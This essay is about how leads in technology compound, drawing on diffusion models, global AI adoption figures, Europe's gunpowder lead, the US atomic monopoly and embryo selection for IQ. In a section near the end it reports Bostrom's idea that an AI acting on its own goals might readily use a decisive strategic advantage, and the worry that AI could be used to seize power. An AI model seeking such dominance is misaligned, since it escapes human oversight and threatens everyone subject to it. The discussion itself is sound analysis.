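In 1820, the average lag in adopting new technology was 42.5 years longer outside the West than in it. When growth was 0.2% a year, as in Europe before industrialisation, a lag of that length made the leaders only 9% richer than the followers. At the modern growth rate of 2%, it makes them 2.3 times as rich. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, a lag of just over four years would have the same effect.

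When lags and intensities both change as they did historically, the income gap in the model widens 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap widened 3.9-fold by Comin and Mestieri's measure, so they say technology accounts for about 75% of the divergence, compared with 80% in their 2013 working paper. Dividing one multiple by the other is an odd way to calculate this share, because a model in which the gap didn't widen at all would still appear to explain 26% of the divergence. Comparing the logarithms avoids this problem and gives 79%, which still supports their conclusion.

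The model can also be run with one factor changed at a time. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, shorter lags would have returned the income ratio in 2000 almost to its 1820 level. If lags had stayed long while intensity diverged, the gap would have widened 3.5-fold. In the nineteenth century the two factors contributed about equally. In the twentieth, poor countries got new technologies sooner, but the growing difference in use more than cancelled the benefit. *Technology Diffusion* (2022) also puts the change at around 1900, and argues that before then, whether a country had a technology at all mattered more.

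These findings don't explain why poor countries used technology less. Comin and Mestieri checked whether the gap in use was larger for technologies that needed more capital, and found no clear pattern. They also note that the quality of institutions has converged over the past 200 years, which counts against institutions as the explanation. Poverty itself could be part of the answer, since people with low incomes often can't afford technologies such as cars. The model allows for this by assuming that demand for technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster than income, the share of the divergence that technology explains falls from 75% to 67%.

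*How do new technologies diffuse* repeats the exercise with 31 technologies, adding newer digital ones and sustainable energy. It finds an average lag of 41 years, and that developing economies use the technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Because it builds on the same model, its results can't be used to check whether the model is right.

More hopefully, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge at about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Some of this is probably due to late starters climbing the steep early part of the curve, and these countries could still have a lower level of use in the long run. They also find that mostly the same countries lead in one technology after another, so new gaps can open while old ones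 close, as with medicines.

### Technology in 1500 and income today

If technological leads compound, places that led centuries ago should still tend to be richer today. *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) tests this by scoring the territory of each modern country from 0 to 1 on its use of 24 technologies in 1500, such as paper, steel, muskets and the magnetic compass. Western Europe averaged 0.94, China 0.88, and the Indian and Arab civilisations 0.70. These scores explain 18% of the variation in countries' (log) income per person in 2002, and a country that scored 1 tends to be five times as rich as one that scored 0.

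Comin and colleagues suggest that having one technology makes the next cheaper to adopt. Medieval clockmaking, for example, taught skills that people later used to build precise factory machines. Leaving out random noise, they write this as

A(t) − A(t−1) = A(t−1)^γ × e^θ,

where A is a country's level of technology and θ covers everything else that makes new technology worth adopting. The exponent γ measures how strongly old technology helps with new. If it is above 1, the leaders grow faster in percentage terms and pull further and further ahead. If it equals 1, relative gaps persist. If it is below 1, followers catch up. The worry about AI amounts to a claim that γ will be at least 1.

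Migration is the most obvious problem with the 1500 result. The territories of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest scores in 1500 and are now among the richest in the world, because European settlers replaced most of their inhabitants through conquest and disease. Comin and colleagues recalculated each country's score using the 1500 scores of the places where its present population's ancestors lived. The adjusted scores explain 50% of the variation in income, and moving from a score of 0 to 1 is associated with a 26-fold increase in income. The adjustment makes the link stronger but harder to interpret, because settlers brought their laws, schooling and political habits as well as their technology.

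Geography accounts for part of the link. Tropical and landlocked countries tend to be poorer, and adjusting for such factors reduces the 26-fold difference to between 6-fold and 13-fold.

To account for institutions, Comin and colleagues compared sectors within the same country. Good laws should help farming, transport, industry and communications alike, so they can't easily explain why a country that was unusually strong in one sector in 1500 is still strong in it. Such advantages did persist, but the coefficient was only 0.29, meaning that about 29% of a sector's lead in 1500 remained five centuries later. Much of the persistence in national wealth may therefore come from something that affects a whole country, and institutions remain a good candidate.

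Reverse causation is less of a problem, because income in 2002 can't have caused technology in 1500. But rich countries might have found more evidence of their own early achievements. Comin and colleagues tried to limit this bias by recording a technology as absent only when they had direct evidence of its absence. They don't claim to have proved that old technology caused modern wealth.

Technological leads also passed from one region to another. In 1000 BC, the Arab countries scored 0.95 for technology and Western Europe scored 0.65. Technology in 1000 BC predicts technology in 1500, but after adjusting for geography it doesn't predict income today.

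### How some countries caught up

Japan had little contact with Western industry in 1820. After 1868 its government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and built model factories, and a century later Japan was one of the world's largest economies. Comin and Mestieri include Japan in their list of 17 "Western" countries. Because Japan is the most famous case of a country catching up with the West, this grouping makes the divergence between Western and non-Western incomes look somewhat larger and more inevitable than it was.

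South Korea was about as poor as Ghana in 1960 and is now a rich country. China began to grow quickly after 1978, but much of its rise came too late to be included in these studies. Comin and Mestieri's income comparison ends in 2000, and Comin, Easterly and Gong's score for China's "current" technology uses figures from 2002 or earlier.

In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that how quickly countries adopted technologies depended mostly on their people's education and skills, their type of government, their openness to trade and whether they had adopted the preceding technologies. Countries became more alike in these respects after the Second World War, and technologies spread faster. The importance of preceding technologies supports the idea that leads compound. But governments can build schools and open ports within a generation, which helps explain how a country that started far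 behind could catch up.

Catching up also required cooperation from richer countries. South Korea built its first large steelworks with Japanese money and engineers, and its manufacturers learned much of what they knew by licensing foreign designs and selling to demanding foreign customers. Companies in rich countries had reason to help because they earned fees and got cheap goods. Those goods were cheap because Korean wages were low, an advantage that would disappear if machines did all the work.

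### Where people use AI

AI has spread much faster than any technology in the table. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by early 2026 Microsoft was publishing estimates of AI use for 147 economies. The adoption lag for a basic chatbot was therefore at most about three years, and probably only months in many countries.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and those for the second quarter from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" broadly means the richer countries.

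| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has barely changed, so use is growing at about the same percentage rate in both groups. If the South keeps adding users at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early 2025 level in 2028, three to four years later.

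Differences between individual countries are much larger. The share is over 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, while Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts it below 10% in some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* (Davison, 2026) reports that South Africa had reached 23.1% by the first quarter of 2026, the highest among the African countries measured.

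Some causes are familiar from older technologies. Microsoft reports that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Language is a newer barrier. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. This barrier can fall quickly, because a developer that improves its model's Korean improves it for every Korean speaker at once. Microsoft attributes the rapid growth of AI use in Asia partly to better performance in Asian languages, and South Korea's share rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in a single quarter.

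A 1.8-fold difference between North and South is small by historical standards and far smaller than the difference in their incomes. But it doesn't reflect how much each person uses AI. Microsoft counts someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs several agents all day. If the average user in the North ran ten times as much AI as the average user in the South, the North would use almost 18 times as much per person, but Microsoft's percentages would be the same. Microsoft also bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so they are probably least reliable where few people own a computer.

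AI therefore fits the first half of Comin and Mestieri's pattern, since it reached almost every country quickly. The second half, unequal use, is less certain but seems likely. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that countries differ sharply in their ability to turn access into productivity, because many lack reliable power, data, skilled workers and good management. Its proposed remedy is cheap "small AI" adapted to local languages and tasks. That could raise use considerably, but the most capable systems would stay with those who already have them.

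Heavy use of AI gives a country little control over the technology. The United States ranks 21st in Microsoft's table, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI, yet American companies develop most of the leading models and decide who may use them. People in Singapore are about twice as likely to use AI as Americans, but they often use models that an American company could withdraw.

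## Gunpowder and the atomic bomb

A country that falls behind in industrial technology ends up poorer than it might have been, but one that falls behind in weapons can lose its independence. Europeans used a lead in gunpowder weapons to take over most of the world, and kept many of their colonies for centuries. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a more dramatic lead, as the only country with atomic bombs, but gained much less from it.

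In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman starts from an estimate that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Both figures include former colonies such as the United States, and Europe itself, which is 8% of the world's land. The 1914 figure is more reliable than the 1800 one, which ranged from 36% to 51% when Hoffman recalculated it, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia he counted as under their control.

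### A tournament between kings

Gunpowder weapons came from China, and by the sixteenth century all the major powers of Europe and Asia had them. Western Europeans kept improving them after others had slowed down. Hoffman defines the technology broadly, to include warships, fortresses, drill and supply as well as guns. He explains Europe's lead with a model of a *tournament*, a contest in which rivals make enormous efforts to win a prize.

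A European king might go to war for territory, trade, glory or the defeat of religious enemies. He enjoyed most of the glory even though his subjects bore most of the burden. Losing was not very dangerous for him either, since between 1500 and 1790 no major western European monarch lost the throne because of defeat in a foreign war.

In the model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P. Anyone who fights must pay a fixed cost b to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. Ruler 1 then mobilises an amount z₁ of soldiers and equipment, at a cost of c₁ per unit. This cost is political, and it is high if new taxes are likely to cause a revolt. Ruler 1's chance of winning equals his share of all the resources mobilised, so his expected gain is

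P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁ × z₁ − b.

Suppose ruler 2 finds it harder to raise resources. Both will fight only if

P ≥ b × (1 + c₂/c₁)²,

and if they do, their total spending will be P / (c₁ + c₂).

If the two rulers have equal political costs, they fight whenever the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If ruler 2's political costs are three times ruler 1's, the prize must be worth at least 16 times the fixed cost, so ruler 2 will usually stay out. Rulers with very unequal political costs therefore tend to live in peace. Heavy spending requires a valuable prize and two rulers who can both raise money at low political cost.

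Spending leads to better weapons because armies learn by doing. Hoffman compares this to drawing straws. Each unit of spending buys one more draw, and the longest straw is the best innovation of that war. Both countries can then copy it, so the next pair of rulers start with more effective forces. France, for example, developed lighter field guns after losing the Seven Years War in 1763, and Napoleon later used them to great effect. But existing knowledge limits how good an innovation can be, so an old technology eventually stops improving unless science raises that limit.

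The model implies four conditions for steady progress in gunpowder weapons:

1. Rulers fight often.
2. They spend heavily on their wars.
3. They rely on gunpowder rather than older weapons.
4. They can easily adopt military innovations, including their enemies'.

Because of the fourth condition, no European king could stay far ahead of the others for long, since they copied him, but this copying helped Europe as a whole pull ahead of everyone else. Hoffman argues that if one king had conquered the rest, innovation would have stopped, because nobody would have dared to challenge him.

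### Falling prices and faster guns

In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, Hoffman (2011) collected prices from England, France and Germany to check whether European weapons improved as the model predicts. If gunsmiths in a competitive market charge less while paying the same for labour and iron, they must have become more productive. In England, the price of a pistol relative to that of a spade fell by a factor of six between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries.

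His median estimate is that productivity in making weapons grew 0.6% a year in England and France, compared with 0.1% or less in most large sectors of pre-industrial economies. Over three centuries, growth of 0.6% a year multiplies output sixfold for the same inputs, while growth of 0.1% increases it by only about a third.

These estimates are based on little data. One of the English comparisons uses only seven prices, and the French estimates for muskets are statistically indistinguishable from zero. But firing rates, which don't depend on prices, also show progress. In 1600 French infantrymen averaged one successful shot every five minutes, partly because most had no gun. By 1750, with better muskets and with bayonets in place of pikes, they averaged two a minute. Neither prices nor firing rates reflect better tactics or supply, so both probably understate the improvement.

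### Why other powers fell behind

Hoffman argues that western Europe met all four conditions continuously from about 1400, while other regions met them only some of the time. China was at war with foreign enemies in 56% of the years from 1500 to 1799, about as often as France or England. But nearly all those wars were against nomads, who were too mobile for cannon and slow-loading muskets to be much use. Mounted archers, an ancient technology with little room for improvement, usually worked better.

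China also raised less in taxes, about 8 grams of silver per person in 1776, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England. Silver bought more labour in China, so these figures exaggerate the difference. Measured against wages, and on assumptions that favour China, France still spent 2.4 times as much per person on its military as China did, and Britain 3.2 times as much.

In eighteenth-century India, wars were constant and armies quickly adopted new weapons, but most innovations came from Europe. Hoffman attributes this largely to the political difficulty of raising money in India. Japan innovated rapidly during its civil wars, then largely stopped once the Tokugawa shoguns imposed peace.

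Lagging countries could buy guns and hire experts, as the Ottomans did, but one expert was rarely enough. When Spain wanted a new French method of boring cannon, the Swiss founder who had perfected it brought a team of skilled workers and obtained the right to impose heavy penalties on any who quit. Rulers farther away found it even harder to assemble such a team. As with medicines today, lagging countries needed know-how as well as the product.

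A model with four conditions could probably fit the histories of half a dozen regions even if it were wrong. Hoffman's argument from timing is stronger. He claims that innovation in China and Japan sped up when the conditions held and stopped when they did not. To explain why Europe met the conditions for so long, he looks outside the model to political history, especially the lack of strong states after the fall of Rome. The economist Dietz Vollrath, in Equitable Growth's *Dumb Luck in Historical Development*, takes this to mean that Europe was lucky.

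### Disease, allies and machine guns

Disease is the main rival explanation. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, months before Hernán Cortés captured it in 1521, and Europeans had some immunity. Hoffman replies that Chinese, Indian and Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity, and that it gave the Portuguese no advantage in Asia. This is a good reason to think immunity doesn't explain why Europeans, rather than Asians, conquered the Americas, but it doesn't show that Europeans could have done so without smallpox. In tropical Africa, where local diseases killed many Europeans, they conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

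Other historians stress the role of local allies. In his final campaign, Cortés had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native American allies. Hoffman argues that the allies joined him because his weapons, including 13 armed boats for fighting on the lake around the city, made victory possible. That seems right, but Cortés would probably have lost without them. Francisco Pizarro's first victory over the Incas is better evidence for the power of European arms and surprise. With 167 men and no native allies, he defeated a bodyguard of more than 5,000 and captured the emperor.

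Industrial weapons can't explain how Europe's lead began, because the Industrial Revolution had barely started in 1800. By then, Europeans had already gained about 27% of the world's land, not counting Europe itself. Industrial weapons matter more in explaining how they gained another 49% by 1914. In 1893, 700 Europeans with machine guns defeated 5,000 Ndebele warriors, who had rifles, in what is now Zimbabwe. Medicine also helped. In the 1820s and 1830s, 97% of British troops in West Africa died or had to leave the army, but by 1913 the death rate was under 1%.

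Cheap borrowing and effective taxation are among the model's conditions for heavy spending, so finance is not really a competing explanation. Hoffman cautions that technology alone doesn't account for Europe's rise.

It is harder to say whether conquest paid for the next lead. Most of the money for armies came from taxes and loans at home, so the lead could have lasted without colonial profits. Colonies could also be cheap to hold because local rulers did much of the governing. Conquering and ruling French West Africa took only 0.29% of France's annual budget.

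Europe's overseas empires broke up fairly quickly after the Second World War and had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, although few colonies had ever matched their rulers' armies. Hoffman cites Europe's military collapse, voters who wanted prosperity at home, and growing opposition in the colonies as causes. But in North America and Australia, where settlers replaced much of the Indigenous population, the settlers' descendants still govern.

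### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test and very close to their upper estimate.

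For most of that time the American arsenal was tiny. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still refers readers to that release for these years. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but the official ones are probably the better guide.

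| Year | Weapons, official series | Total explosive power, official series | Weapons, Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 megatons | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 megatons | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 megatons | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 megatons | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 megatons | 235 |

### The Baruch Plan

American officials knew that the monopoly would end and considered trading it for international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals, from the physicist Niels Bohr's in July 1944 to the last in June 1946. The most ambitious was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped. Under its plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. The plan relied less on inspections than on an international staff of scientists who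 would run the industry themselves (OSTI, *International Control*).

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards.

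Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had several. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Losing the veto also mattered to Moscow because Western countries and their allies could usually outvote it.

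The plan might have failed even without Baruch's changes, which critics have blamed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the original report also depended on Soviet cooperation, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. He probably would have rejected any plan that stopped it. Congress might also have rejected international ownership, since in 1946 it passed a law that cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain.

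### Proposals for an ultimatum

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The best known is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, though accounts of his position often omit his conditions. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes advocating an attack on the Soviet Union from advocating a threat to attack unless it accepted international control. Russell publicly favoured the threat and usually predicted that it would work. In a December 1947 speech, he proposed that a powerful alliance invite the Soviet Union to join and go to war if it refused, adding that he thought it would agree.

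He grew more pessimistic in 1948. In a private letter that May, he still supported an ultimatum but no longer expected the Russians to "yield without war". In November he told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet aggression continued, war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would be better than war afterwards. When newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, he denied having made one. Yet in 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996). Perkins concludes that Russell did support a conditional form of preventive war. That seems fair, although anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out, as Russell later acknowledged.

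The mathematician John von Neumann was apparently more direct. He supposedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask "why not today?" A magazine obituary published the quotation in 1957, but he reportedly made the remark in 1950. It is therefore evidence that he favoured attacking a country that had already tested a bomb, but only weak evidence of what he would have done with the monopoly.

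Neither man was in a position to decide. The military drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks, and Perkins names two of them, BROILER and TROJAN. But armed forces plan for many wars that governments never start.

### Why the monopoly bought so little

The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over eastern Europe, where communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but the United States and its allies broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

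The bomb may still have mattered in Berlin, where Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transport planes and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one. Nobody can observe the wars a weapon prevents, so it is safer to say that the monopoly didn't let the United States dictate terms than that it achieved nothing.

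Part of the reason is that an atomic attack would probably not have defeated the Soviet Union. In 1948 the United States had only about 30 bombers adapted to carry atomic bombs. A committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949 that successful strikes on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by themselves force a surrender. The Soviet Union had just won a war against Germany in which it lost about 27 million people. Its army could also have responded by overrunning western Europe, and the United States could not easily have prevented this because it had sent most of its soldiers home.

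A scarcity of bombs can't fully explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union, because it still hadn't attacked by 1952, when it had 841 weapons and the Soviets had perhaps a few dozen. Moral and political restraint must have played some part. In August 1950, when Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, the administration quickly disowned the idea. But restraint is hard to separate from fear, since by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with a few bombs of its own.

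Historians commonly estimate that espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly by one or two years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. Without spying, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, when the United States had 299 and 438 weapons respectively. The larger stockpile would have put the United States in a stronger position, but probably not an overwhelming one. The bombing of Hiroshima had also already shown that an atomic bomb was possible, which was the most valuable secret.

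I think the short lead time is the most important of these explanations, because building an arsenal took much longer. If the monopoly had lasted until 1956, and production had grown as it actually did, the United States would have had 3,692 weapons with more than 2,000 times the explosive power of its 1949 stockpile.

But with no rival in sight, production might not have grown as it did. The Soviet test and the Korean War persuaded Truman to expand it enormously, and without them Congress might have been content with a few hundred bombs. Hoffman's model implies the same, since a ruler whom nobody opposes has no reason to spend on the military.

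### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. He mainly asks whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would gain such a lead. He discusses the atomic monopoly as a rough precedent and suggests that the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage.

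The Harmon committee's estimates suggest that the United States didn't have a decisive advantage by 1949, though a longer monopoly and a determined effort to build bombs might have produced one. The American lead resembles Bostrom's scenario in that a single government suddenly got a revolutionary capability and knew that its rivals were a few years behind. Europe's lead brought it closer to world domination, but no single European state ever had a decisive advantage over the others. Portugal, Spain, France and Britain spent much of the period fighting one another. Pizarro perhaps had something like a decisive advantage over the Incas, though only in one region and with the help of a civil war among them.

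Bostrom points out that leaders might decline to use a decisive advantage because they are unsure that they have it, fear the consequences of failure or have moral objections. All three probably affected American decisions about the atomic bomb. He thinks an AI acting on its own goals might have fewer such doubts, which would make the atomic precedent less reassuring if AI systems made the decision.

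Even a much larger nuclear arsenal would have been a poor tool for governing. The United States could have threatened to destroy Moscow, but such a threat is hard to believe in a dispute over road access to Berlin. If it had carried out the threat, somebody would still have had to occupy and run a vast, hostile country. Europeans could use gunpowder weapons for small gains as well as large ones, because the weapons could protect a fort, seize a port or put down a revolt. Local soldiers and officials also helped them rule. AI might combine some of the advantages of both technologies, because it could do the work of those soldiers and officials as well as improve weapons. This is one reason people worry about its use to seize power.

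## Genetic enhancement and the fear of a hereditary upper class

Families can try to buy a lasting advantage by choosing which genes their children inherit. Unlike the benefits of a medicine, a genetic advantage can pass to grandchildren, so critics of genetic enhancement fear that the wealthy families who get it first will become a hereditary upper class.

### What parents can buy in 2026

The product on sale today is *embryo screening*. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfers one embryo to the womb. A screening company reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo and calculates *polygenic scores*, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as height. The parents then choose an embryo partly by its scores. Screening does not change any DNA, so the child gets only genes its parents already carry.

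*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) names four American companies in this business: Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid. Orchid calculates only health risks, according to Michigan Public (2026), while Nucleus and Herasight also predict intelligence.

Prices vary widely. Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, or $25,000 for ten. Nucleus announced its service at $5,999, when most competitors charged $15,000 to $20,000, according to Western Standard. *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies' Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026) reports prices of up to $50,000. IVF adds tens of thousands of dollars per cycle, and Live Science (2026) notes that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income Americans, doesn't cover it.

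Cheaper DNA sequencing would remove only part of this barrier, because IVF would still require hormone injections, a procedure to collect the eggs and a skilled laboratory. Porneso adds that ranking doesn't work well with fewer than five embryos, so it is a bad fit for infertile couples. It best suits people who can produce ten or more, many of whom have no medical need for IVF.

### How much intelligence the money buys

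The gains expected from embryo screening were small in 2019, when *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al.) estimated them at about 2.5 IQ points on average, or 2.5 cm if parents selected for height instead.

The scores have improved since then. In September 2026 Nucleus published a model that uses about 7 million variants and projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. But Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that this is the difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Parents who chose without scores would, on average, get an embryo midway between the two, so the expected gain is about half that, or 7.2 points.

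A short formula gives almost the same answer:

gain = i × 15 × √(r² / 2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and r² is the share of that variation the polygenic score explains. The formula halves r² because siblings vary genetically half as much as the whole population. The factor i is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo typically exceeds the average one, which is 1.16 with five embryos and 1.54 with ten. Nucleus's score explains about 19% of the variation, so the gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 15 × √0.095, or 7.1 points.

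Because i grows slowly, spending more on embryos soon adds little. Twenty embryos would raise the gain only to 8.6 points, and parents would need several hundred to double the original gain.

Independent estimates are somewhat lower. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 6 points, assuming that a standard polygenic score explains at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. It also notes that a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight claims a gain of 6 points from only five embryos.

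Part of the disagreement may come from the use of short intelligence tests, which are unreliable and make polygenic scores look less accurate than they are. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on thousands of sibling pairs. After correcting for measurement error, it found an association of about 0.45 with general ability, which implies an r² of about 20% and a gain of 7.3 points from selecting among ten embryos. A gain of 6 to 7 points therefore looks plausible for parents of European descent with ten healthy embryos, though few IVF patients have that many.

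Parents of non-European descent would probably gain less, because most genetic studies have used people of European descent. The 2026 score kept 66% of its effect among African Americans, which would reduce the gain to about 4.8 points. UC Davis reports that a score for years of schooling explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans and 5% among siblings, but almost none among people of colour. Selection could therefore widen existing inequalities even if everyone could afford it.

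An average gain also doesn't mean a company can reliably identify the best embryo. Karavani and colleagues tested height scores on 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus hadn't shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Its 7.2-point estimate could still be about right, but it comes from a model, and nobody has followed selected children into adulthood.

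Many parents care more about disease, where companies' claims can sound more impressive than they should. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* gives the example of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Choosing the best of ten embryos might cut the risk by 45% but reduce body mass index by only about one point. Both figures can be true because many people are just above the threshold, but someone who moves from 41 to 40 is hardly healthier. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic screening.

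Embryo editing could in principle achieve more than selection, because it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. But Porneso notes that a single variant adds at most about two millimetres to height, and that scientists don't know what most of the relevant variants do. Embryo editing would have to change a great many variants safely to have much effect on a trait such as intelligence.

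Editing also remains experimental. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015 the US Congress has stopped regulators from considering trials that would create children from edited embryos, but investors have begun to fund research.

### How an advantage passes down a family

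Suppose that a family selects embryos in every generation and gains g points each time. A child's expected genetic value is the average of its parents' values, plus g. If one parent has an advantage A over the general population and the other has none, then the child's advantage is

A / 2 + g.

The first selected child has an advantage of g. Its own selected child has 1.5g, the next has 1.75g, and the advantage never exceeds 2g, because at that level marriage halves it to g and selection only restores what was lost. But if both parents come from equally selected families, their child's advantage is

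A + g,

which grows by g in every generation.

The results for Nucleus's estimate of 7.2 points are:

| Generation | Partners from the general population | Partners from equally selected families |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Second | 10.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Third | 12.6 points | 21.6 points |
| Fourth | 13.5 points | 28.8 points |
| Eventual limit | 14.4 points | None |

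If scores vary as much within the selected group as outside it, a random member of a group with a 7.2-point average advantage would outscore a random unselected person about 63% of the time. At 14.4 points that rises to 75%, and at 28.8 points to 91%. The first two groups would overlap heavily with everyone else, but the third could plausibly look like a separate class.

Real marriages would probably fall between these extremes. If partners have on average a fraction m of the family's advantage, the limit is 2g / (1 − m). When m is 0.5, the limit is 4g, or about 29 points. When m is 0.9, it is 20g, but the family would need about 14 generations, or four centuries, to get halfway to it. Whether a hereditary class forms therefore depends heavily on whom the selected children marry.

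The model assumes that g stays constant, which is unlikely. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* explains that when people choose partners with similar traits, their children can become more alike genetically, which leaves parents less variation to select from. Selection also gradually uses up variation. The page also reports that some genetic variants associated with higher intelligence in children who carry them appear to be associated with lower intelligence when only the parents carry them. If that effect were real, part of the gain might reverse in the next generation, but the cause is more likely an unknown flaw in the studies.

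The model also assumes that the general population does not change and that the family never stops selecting. A family that stopped, and whose members married unselected partners, would lose half its advantage in each generation. An advantage of 14.4 points would shrink to 1.8 after three generations. However, better technology could increase g.

Even an advantage that grows by g each time doesn't strictly compound, because it grows by a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. It would compound only if a larger advantage let the family get a larger g. Cleverer descendants might earn more money, but spending it on extra embryos would add little to g, so they would need a better technology that others couldn't buy.

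Human generations are also much longer than AI lead times. At 30 years per generation, the fourth selected generation would be born 90 years after the first. Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less, so at least 30 such lags would fit into one human generation. A child whose parents chose its embryo in 2026 will turn 25 in about 2052, and by then AI may have greatly changed the value of human intelligence.

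A technique called *iterated embryo selection* could make this comparison misleading. Scientists have turned mouse stem cells into eggs and produced healthy pups from them. If the same worked in people, a laboratory could select the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed how this might fit many generations of selection into a few years. It would also avoid the limit on what a single round can achieve.

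### From unequal enhancement to unequal rights

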